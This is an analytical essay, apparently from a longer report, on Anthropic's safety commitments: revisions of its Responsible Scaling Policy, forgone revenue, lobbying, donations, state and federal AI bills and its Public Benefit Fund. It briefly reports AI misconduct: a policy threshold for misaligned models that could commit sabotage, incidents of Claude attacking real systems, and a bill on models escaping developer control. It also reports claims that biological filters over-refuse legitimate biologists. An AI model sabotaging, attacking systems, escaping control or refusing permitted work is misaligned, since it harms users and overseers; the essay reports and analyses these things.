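When a company holds back a model until it can protect people from it, the sales it gives up are a safety investment that doesn't appear in any budget, staff list or bibliography. Anthropic set out when it would do this in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own rules on which protections it needs as its models become more dangerous. It has revised the rules eight times since 2023, and in February 2026 it withdrew the best-known promise in them.

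### How the policy works

The RSP covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or global stability. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes four capability thresholds at which Anthropic thinks a developer needs stronger protections. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

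| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep at least its present "ASL-3" protections: filters, vetting of users who need exemptions, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security controls |
| New chemical and biological weapons | It can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the likeliest threats |
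| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the overall risk |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment systematically, and improve its own search for jailbreaks |

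Doubling here means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If developers usually gain a factor of 3 each year from more compute and another factor of 3 from better methods, for a combined factor of 9, meeting the threshold would take a factor of about 81 in one year.

Anthropic's own plans differ most from its advice to the industry on automated research. It thinks a developer whose AI can automate research should be able to argue convincingly that its models are secure even against hackers working for the most capable states and against its own chief executive. Anthropic itself promises projects to explore such security. It expects to lead the industry but doesn't guarantee the result.

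Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the Trust have to approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too. In ordinary cases, then, the people who would have to delay a profitable model are responsible for the company's profits or work for someone who is.

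The policy includes some checks. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least 200 employees see each report without redactions, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

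### From 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the first version, from September 2023, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's protections would keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

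The second version, of October 2024, kept the promise but loosened the procedures. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that its models were well short of the thresholds. Full assessments could now be six months apart instead of three, and tests no longer had to include a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

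Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had fallen short of the first version. One round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal in each case. Two of the looser rules correspond to two of these breaches, since the new version lengthened the testing interval and dropped the margin. Anthropic may have learned from experience, or it may have relaxed rules it found inconvenient. But outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the three-day delay if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it.

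The two revisions in 2025 were smaller. In March Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons. In May it dropped its requirement to protect ASL-3 models against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came from many people using a model without its filters, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft.

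### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, removed the promise to meet an absolute standard of safety regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also stopped listing controls for future safety levels, which it had found too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that a system is safe.

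The rewrite kept the protections against known weapons, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Trust's role and the channels for reporting breaches. It added Risk Reports, outside review of those reports, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. It also added promises to delay that depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic is about to develop a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level is already safe, it will delay until it matches them.

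Neither condition is likely to be met often. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", so a clear lead is unlikely. The other condition fails if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

Anthropic's reason for the change is the free-rider problem that Olson and Zeckhauser described among the NATO allies. If one developer pauses and the rest carry on, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. The old promise was strong evidence of an unusual contribution because it didn't depend on anyone else, whereas a company that will do its part once the others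 do theirs is behaving like an ordinary ally.

It is unclear how much the old promise was worth, since the board could always change the policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite from inside Anthropic, pointed out that earlier versions warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. Many people had nevertheless taken the policy as a binding commitment. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that the company wouldn't follow in practice. It valued the new reports and goals but noted that they still rest largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

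Anthropic has revised the third version of the policy four times. In April it stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it sees fit, and gave the Trust a say over outside reviews. In July it went from sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance to sharing them with at least 200 people, about 4% of the September workforce. It also narrowed the threshold for automated research, which now requires AI progress to speed up overall. Automation that only offsets a slowdown from other causes doesn't meet it.

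Anthropic reached the narrower threshold within months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company told investors so on November 10, basing the judgment on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably hadn't crossed the threshold. Zinner saw no contradiction, because the system card was about one model and the investor statement was about where the research was heading.

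The distinction still matters for the policy. Before 2026, Anthropic had to have adequate safeguards before going further once it crossed a threshold. Now crossing a threshold triggers the projects in the last row of the table. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold and redactions hide something important.

The Risk Reports give outsiders more to dispute than the old policy did. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and then lists ways the case could be wrong. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the method of one Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

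### One roadmap goal from start to finish

Anthropic describes the goals on its Roadmap as public goals on which it will openly grade itself, rather than hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives finished and altered goals, so readers can track them individually.

Anthropic runs a bounty programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks in its filters. On February 19, 2026, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants combined. The goal covered at least its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, but had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, because nobody knew whether the research would work. It built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of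 the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April 20 and September 11. It declared the goal complete on October 6, 87 days early.

This is a well-designed goal, with a deadline and outside competitors to beat. Its weakness is that deciding whether Anthropic's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders' takes judgement, since one jailbreak that works on everything may matter more than twenty that work on a single question. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and assessed the result itself. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without both lists of jailbreaks, which would be reckless to publish, though evaluators working inside the company could look at them.

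The goal is also weak evidence of motive. An automated tester that runs around the clock may well be cheaper than paying hundreds of people, so a company with no special concern for safety might have wanted one too.

Other goals have been easier to meet. In April Anthropic reported that it had launched its ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching the projects is far short of achieving the security they aim for, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that on October 19 Anthropic published a goal to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

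### Income given up

A delayed product costs a company the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned without the delay. Accounts record only the first amount, and even the company can only guess the second, so nobody can audit a claim to have sacrificed revenue the way they could audit a claim to have spent money. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Four cases give some idea of how much that could be.

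**Mythos.** In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to offer to the public, mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks. About two months later it released Fable, a version of the model with guardrails. Suppose general access would have raised revenue by 10% (an invented figure). Two months of second-quarter revenue came to about $7.7 billion, so the wait would have cost $770 million. By comparison, Anthropic's safety research used at most $537 million of compute over the entire half-year, if July's 6% was typical. Forgone revenue, which would not appear in a budget, could therefore be the largest part of Anthropic's safety investment.

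Withholding Mythos could also have cost Anthropic close to nothing. Revenue more than doubled that quarter without general access to the model. Compute was scarce across the industry, and a company that can already sell all its capacity loses little by keeping one model back. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) sympathized with cynics who treat such warnings as marketing and asked why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous would release Fable at all, but still found the case for a cautious release believable. Outsiders can confirm the dates and test how well the released models attack computer systems, but they can't confirm the lost sales.

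Shortly after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both models for every customer. It believed the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it exposed were minor. Any income it lost to the order doesn't count as safety investment, because Anthropic didn't choose to give it up.

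**Biological safeguards.** Anthropic's filters block requests that might help someone make a biological weapon. They cost money to run and sometimes turn away legitimate biologists. Mowshowitz calls the filtering "crazy aggressive", but Anthropic reports that later versions of its Constitutional Classifiers refused few harmless requests. Both could be right if the refusals fall mostly on a small group of customers who work in biology, and the total cost would then be modest.

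The threat appears to be real. In September, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported that the company had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported such work. But any developer would fear a biological attack that investigators traced to its model, so even a company indifferent to safety would do much of this filtering. Anthropic's contribution is unusual only to the extent that it filters more strictly than such a company would.

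This is the easiest of the four cases to check. Anyone could ask Claude and its rivals the same few hundred harmless biology questions and count the refusals. That would measure strictness, but not how many customers left or whether the filters would stop a competent attacker.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, Slashdot, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

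The delay probably cost something, since a model that starts late will usually reach customers late. But Anthropic could use the chips in the meantime for other research or to serve customers, at a time when it was paying high prices for short-term capacity.

Moving staff may be the bigger investment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If the two groups total 150 people, they make up 2.8% of the September workforce. Olson's estimate of safety staff at the four big developers together was only 3.4%. Many of the new jobs seem to be in security and monitoring, so a strict count of safety researchers would rise by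 less.

Neither of the RSP's conditions for a compulsory delay seems to have applied, so this is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to bear costs than anything the policy required. It also went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, having concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would admit evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did.

There are less generous explanations. Rumours were circulating that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and on December 5 it and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A company with such a model has an urgent private reason to guard its weights. Anthropic's shares also rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of about $100 billion at its listing valuation. Share prices move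 for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss.

METR's team inside the company could confirm when the training run starts, and could also confirm that Anthropic makes a smaller sacrifice Amodei announced at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

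The S-1 estimates that 5% to 7% of 2026 revenue came from customers who broke the rules. At the third quarter's revenue rate, that is $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year.

The estimate covers revenue that Anthropic received before it found the violations, not money it gave up by enforcing its rules. Anthropic gave up whatever those customers would have paid afterwards if it had let them stay. That loss would be smaller if some of them came back under other names, or if other customers wanted the capacity. The percentage also doesn't separate dangerous violations from fraud or spam, which any company would want to stop. An unkind reading is that it shows how much Anthropic earned from misuse that its safeguards were slow to catch.

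Outsiders can't check the estimate, but it appears in a document that can make a company liable if it misleads investors. That liability also gave Anthropic a reason unrelated to safety to disclose the estimate, since investors need to know that some of the revenue might disappear.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been sharing with Congress leaked. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin then publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed nine things from the past year that fitted badly with its reputation. Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz published the exchange.

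| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; $500 billion of deals for compute; Claude leading 26% of AI development; heavy use of compute to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business, and it began before Amodei's September call for a slowdown |
| The 2026 rewrite of the RSP; a separate and weaker compliance framework, with no binding rules on models in use inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
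| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration; a comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill, which would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better, but a company that never makes a mistake is probably being too cautious |

Amodei then listed choices from the same period that had helped safety and, in Amodei's view, cost the company a good deal: the delay to Mythos, the biological safeguards, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, a dispute with the Department of War, and support for export controls and for California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. The list also included long risk reports, an essay on policy and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei thought these choices far outweighed Calvin's nine. Mowshowitz agreed that they had come at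 substantial cost, but believed that in several cases other considerations, some not public, had forced Anthropic to make them.

The two lists cover different things, so one can't outweigh the other. Amodei's is about what Anthropic gave up, while much of Calvin's is about how fast Anthropic is pushing AI forward. Someone who fears that speed won't be reassured that the company turned down some Chinese customers. In terms of safety share, Amodei lists additions to the safety investment and Calvin's first four items increase the total it has to keep up with, and a company can do a lot of both.

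Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree over whether Anthropic needs to be at the frontier. Amodei's strategy, the "race to the top", is to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others copy it. This works best if the company is a leading one, though Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field. If that is right, Anthropic needs the chips and compute deals to have that influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei concedes the strategy still works to some extent from behind. He also argues that Anthropic's safety standard is too low to justify the race.

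Calvin's strongest point is about the letter to Congress. Anthropic told lawmakers that the incidents in which Claude attacked real systems were not evidence of misaligned goals, but its own published assessment also found faults in Claude's behaviour. Anthropic did publish the honest account, but it had given lawmakers a more comfortable one. Calvin's point about the RSP rewrite is also fair, because a promise to pause was supposed to remove flexibility.

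Amodei's case is strongest where Anthropic turned down money that rivals could take, as with sales to Chinese companies. But a company that wants export controls for strategic reasons and good relations with Washington also gains something from refusing those sales.

### When safety sells

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in the S-1 that its focus on safety may attract business customers and that its precautions may slow it relative to rivals. Both effects are plausible. A bank choosing an assistant for its staff, for example, may assume that a company worried about human extinction is also careful about smaller things. But lawyers write the risk sections of such filings to cover every possibility, so neither statement shows how large the effect is.

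Safety also helps Anthropic recruit and keep staff. Nolan found a warning in the filing that morale could fall and employees could leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its values. Amodei says many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Other companies then take more interest in the practice.

A precaution's cost to Anthropic is the income it gives up minus the income it brings in through customers, recruits and reputation. If a delay lost $500 million of sales and won $300 million of contracts from cautious businesses (invented figures), the contribution would be $200 million. If it won $600 million of contracts, the company would have delayed for profit alone. Portugal is a similar case in the NATO figures. It spent heavily on defence for a small country, but the spending also served its colonies.

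The cynical reading has limits. A reputation for sacrifice is valuable only if people believe the company has sometimes made a real one, and if a company never lost anything by its precautions, its own employees, who include many of the people best able to judge, would eventually notice. The returns are also slow and uncertain, while the lost sales are immediate. And if safety were plainly profitable, rivals who care only about profit should have invested as much as Anthropic in proportion to their size, and Anthropic's relative contribution would be about 1. Judging by published papers, it is somewhat higher, so either rivals are missing an opportunity or Anthropic is spending money on something that the market doesn't reward.

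According to Thompson, people at Anthropic feel entitled to compete aggressively, and even to defy the government, because they sincerely believe that they are the responsible ones. On this view, their belief in safety is real but also helps the business, perhaps more than a calculated pose would. The sincerity that the departing researchers vouched for is therefore a poor guide to how much the company will give up for safety.

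The race to the top depends on safety being profitable, since rivals who don't share Anthropic's worries will copy only what is profitable. If it succeeded completely, every frontier developer would match Anthropic's precautions, so everyone would be safer and Anthropic's relative contribution would fall to 1. The figure would also fall to 1 if Anthropic kept weakening its promises until it was no more careful than the others.

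## Policy staff, political spending and public-benefit commitments

A law can impose precautions on rivals that would never adopt them for profit, so a company worried about AI may improve safety more by hiring a good lobbyist than by hiring another researcher. Anthropic spends little on politics compared with research. Federal disclosure rules make part of its political spending easy to check, but the share that goes to safety is much harder to determine, because the people who ask Congress for safety rules also lobby it about power supplies and defence contracts.

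### Policy staff

There is little official evidence on the size of Anthropic's policy team. In its federal lobbying disclosure for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) named seven in-house lobbyists, three of them new. All three had worked for Congress, and one had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. The company registered in March 2024, so it built this group in about two years. The seven lobbyists made up about 0.2% of its staff at the time.

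The whole policy team must be larger than the number of people listed on the federal lobbying form. The form omits staff who work only on state bills, relations with foreign governments or policy papers. It also omits the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house group for studying how AI affects society. No federal form covers the Institute, so outsiders know its size and growth only from what Anthropic announces. Adding its staff to a count of safety staff could count some people twice, because its subject overlaps with that of the societal impacts team.

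### Lobbying

Anthropic's lobbying has grown every year, though far more slowly than its revenue.

| Period | Federal lobbying | Per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $280,000 | $6.83 |
| 2024 | $720,000 | $1.87 |
| 2025 | $3.1 million | $0.68 |
| First half of 2026 | $3.53 million | $0.22 |

The first two amounts come from Longterm Wiki, which uses disclosures that the research group OpenSecrets compiled. The 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the half-year total comes from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report that cites the Financial Times. Anthropic reports under definitions that cover only federal lobbying, so the table excludes its work on California's bills.

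POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* gives only a combined third-quarter figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, about $7.5 million, which was 23% more than in the second quarter. If Anthropic's spending rose at the same rate, it was about $2.4 million.

| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
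| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |

Anthropic quickly overtook OpenAI in lobbying spending. In the first quarter of 2025 it had spent $360,000 to OpenAI's $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that both companies set records in the second quarter of 2026. Meta spends far more than either. It spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that it spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026.

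The order changes when lobbying is measured relative to revenue: Anthropic lobbies more heavily than Meta, but probably not much more heavily than OpenAI. Anthropic spent 68 cents per $1,000 of revenue in 2025. Meta's spending would have matched that rate if its revenue had been about $39 billion, but its revenue is several times that. OpenAI's spending in the first half of 2026 works out to 34 cents per $1,000 at its 2025 sales rate. Its sales have presumably grown since, which would bring its rate close to Anthropic's 22 cents.

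None of this shows what the money was for. Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying disclosure lists 16 subjects without dividing the spending among them. They include export controls, AI legislation and standards, energy supply, building permits, Defense Department purchasing, children's online safety, health care and the Census Bureau's budget. A company indifferent to safety would have lobbied on most of these subjects too. In June, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's newest models set off what Axios called a scramble to negotiate, so some of the second quarter's lobbying was about getting the company's own products back on sale.

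### Donations

Anthropic has given much more in political donations than it has spent on lobbying. It gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) described the group as a nonpartisan organisation that educates the public about AI and works with politicians of both parties who want safeguards. It said both donations were solely for public education and policy, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence the election of any candidate.

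Money given under such a condition can free other money for campaigns. If an organisation has $40 million that it may spend only on education and $10 million that it may spend on anything, the larger sum can pay for the education work and the whole $10 million can go to campaigns. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post story, called Public First Action a super PAC and reported that it gave $3 million to a group backing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Earle described this as part of a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Bores lost to an opponent who benefited from attacks by Leading the Future, a rival group with links to OpenAI.

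The $40 million comes to $1.20 per $1,000 of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, more than five times the rate it spent on lobbying. Rivals' donations are harder to compare, because a group's links to OpenAI don't establish how much OpenAI itself gave.

Anthropic's donations and lobbying in those nine months came to about $46 million. Counting all of it as safety investment would add between 4% and 12% to the estimated cost of its safety research compute over the same period, depending on how much of its compute went to research. Leaving it out therefore hardly affects the safety share. The spending could still matter a great deal for safety if it helped to pass a strong law, or do harm if it helped to weaken one. Anthropic's record on particular bills is better evidence of these effects than the amounts it spent.

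### SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic didn't support the original version in 2024 and proposed amendments. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic sent a cautious letter of support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, says Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, which describes the company's position in July 2024 but leaves out the later letter.

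Amodei explained the change in a post on December 7, 2026, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one big AI company was neutral towards it, and all of them detested it. Amodei spent weeks on the text, sketched alternative structures and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade the other companies to soften their opposition, but they found even the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to weaken it further. Amodei phoned the governor to repeat the company's support.

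Amodei partly blames safety advocates for the rise of the coalition that fought AI regulation through 2025 and 2026. In Amodei's view, they helped create it by pushing a bill that was too strong and making it a partisan cause online.

The disagreement is about whether the stronger bill could have become law. Amodei is fairly sure it couldn't. The governor's veto of the weaker version supports that view, since he would hardly have signed a stronger one. But the concessions Anthropic obtained were meant to get the bill signed and didn't, and they reduced what it would have required of Anthropic. Outsiders can read Anthropic's letters, but they have only Amodei's account of the private negotiations.

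### SB 53

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to be more open about safety. Lansing calls it far weaker than SB 1047 and sees the endorsement as good publicity. Amodei replies that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which contributed to the bill, and that the bill's sponsor had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral.

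A sceptic could say that a law on openness adds little work for Anthropic, because the company already published a safety policy and long reports on its models, while rivals that published less would have to do more. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that companies benefit from regulation because "it hinders your competitors".

This suspicion about SB 53 is fair, but it explains less about Anthropic's later positions. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic broke with other big technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. That would cost Anthropic money too. Amodei also claims a key part in an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country, and says this willingness to fight is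 one reason some government departments have been hostile to the company. In its S-1, quoted by Lansing, Anthropic warns that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors".

### The leaked federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and many safety advocates didn't think the federal rules offered in exchange were rigorous.

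*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

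Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill then before Congress, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, set out the main objections:

- Evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
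- The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that stopping a dangerous model might become harder than under existing law.
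- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim also thought some of the draft's provisions were better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates research. Mowshowitz thought the draft as a whole was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

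Anthropic's spokesperson first defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then said that congressional offices had wanted to see how its published proposals would look as legislation, and that the draft didn't include everything it hoped to see in law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a draft shown to legislators becomes a starting point for bargaining, even if its sponsor would ideally want something different.

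In December Amodei went further, saying that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as an apparently complete bill and that the clause on state laws was too broad. Amodei explained not having read the draft by saying it was a quick attempt to be useful rather than a serious push to pass a law. Amodei also said that future federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. But Amodei still defended the role of the courts, arguing that agencies that can block products at will often follow no rigorous procedure and end up more lenient than agencies that have to justify each decision to a judge.

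That may well be true of some agencies, but it answers only one of the objections. It doesn't explain why the judge should weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it, or why state courts should lose their powers. Amodei hadn't read the text, which makes a deliberate scheme less likely. It also means that Anthropic's lobbyists offered Congress a national safety law that its chief executive hadn't checked, two years after he had spent weeks on a state bill.

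Neither principle nor self-interest alone easily explains the three episodes. Anthropic has repeatedly backed rules that most of its rivals opposed, but preferred milder versions than safety advocates wanted. Both could follow from an honest judgement about what can pass, though the milder versions also suit the company. A fair count of safety investment would include its work for SB 53 and the Massachusetts proposal, but not the cost of circulating the federal draft, at least until Anthropic has rewritten it.

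### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic's Public Benefit Report of October 2026 is the kind of report that Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to give their stockholders at least every two years. Such a report must state the board's goals for promoting the public benefit, the standards used to measure progress, the facts under those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

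The board chooses the standards, and the law doesn't require an outside auditor unless the company's charter does. A report of this kind therefore measures progress towards the company's own goals. A company could meet every goal while the share of its staff and compute devoted to safety fell, unless the board had made that share one of its standards. Because companies choose different goals, readers can't use these reports to compare their relative contributions to safety.

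### The Public Benefit Fund

On October 18 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the terms. Anthropic chose to make the Fund a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that the Fund could switch between kinds of giving. The Fund won't use its Anthropic equity for lobbying or political giving, but Anthropic itself can still spend its own money on both.

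At the $83 offer price, 5% of the shares outstanding would be worth about $54 billion, roughly 100 times the most that Anthropic's safety research compute could have cost in the first half of 2026. The stake could also grow each time Anthropic's value rises by 50%, but the announcement can be read as measuring each rise from the previous step or from the original baseline. If Anthropic's value tripled, it would pass two steps under the first reading and the stake could reach 9%. Under the second, it would pass four and the stake could reach 13%. The board decides on every addition, so the stake could also stay at 5%.

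EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the proposed fund and earlier pledges by founders and employees would together dedicate about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit. That is an unusually large amount for a company of this size to promise to give away, but it isn't an investment in AI safety.

The main reason not to count the Fund as safety spending is its purpose. Anthropic's examples are large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) likewise lists nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic effects. Paying someone who has lost a job to AI may be just and generous, but it doesn't make a model more honest or harder to misuse. Even the $200 million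 that Anthropic had already committed to AI's effects on work would count as safety only under the broadest definition, which includes the study of social effects.

Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company, separate from the Fund's work, because that research has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". This is an unusually plain admission that safety research has some commercial value, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how much.

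Anthropic's charitable programmes also mix public benefit with commercial interest. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic pays members of its Claude Corps to work at nonprofits, and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free credits to use Claude. The grants total at least $4 million. The programme helps the charities and also gets them used to relying on Anthropic's product.

Timing is also a problem, because shares that a company puts into its own subsidiary have not yet funded anything and could lose half their value before the Fund sells them. Counting all $54 billion in 2026 would make Anthropic's safety share look enormous that year and leave nothing to count when the Fund made its grants. Rijo reported a $2.0 billion third-quarter charge for matching donations, which is closer to real giving, but some of those donations may have gone to AI safety groups and others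 to unrelated causes.

The Fund could pay for safety work later, and its grants for that work would then count in the year it made them. Independent evaluators might be the most useful recipients, because they need money and are among the few people who can check Anthropic's claims. Funding them could be awkward, though, because METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and a large gift from a developer's own fund would give the public a reason to doubt the results.

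## How independent raters score Anthropic against other developers

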